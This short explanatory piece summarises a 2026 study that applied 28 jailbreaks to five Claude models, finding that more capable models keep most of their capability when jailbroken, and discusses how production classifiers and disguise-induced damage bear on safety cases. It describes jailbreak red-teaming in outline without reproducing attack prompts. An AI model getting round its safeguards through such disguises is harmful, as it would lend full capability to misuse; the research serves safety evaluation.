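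Newer models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a substitute for dangerous ones. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when allowed to reason as long as possible. Losses were larger on reasoning-heavy tasks and in a preliminary test of longer agentic tasks. The paper concludes that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

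Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current production classifiers, and the disguises that do may be more elaborate and do more damage to the model's answers. But more capable models can follow elaborate disguises more easily, so the protection this damage provides is likely to weaken unless the classifiers force attackers to use disguises that damage the answers even more.
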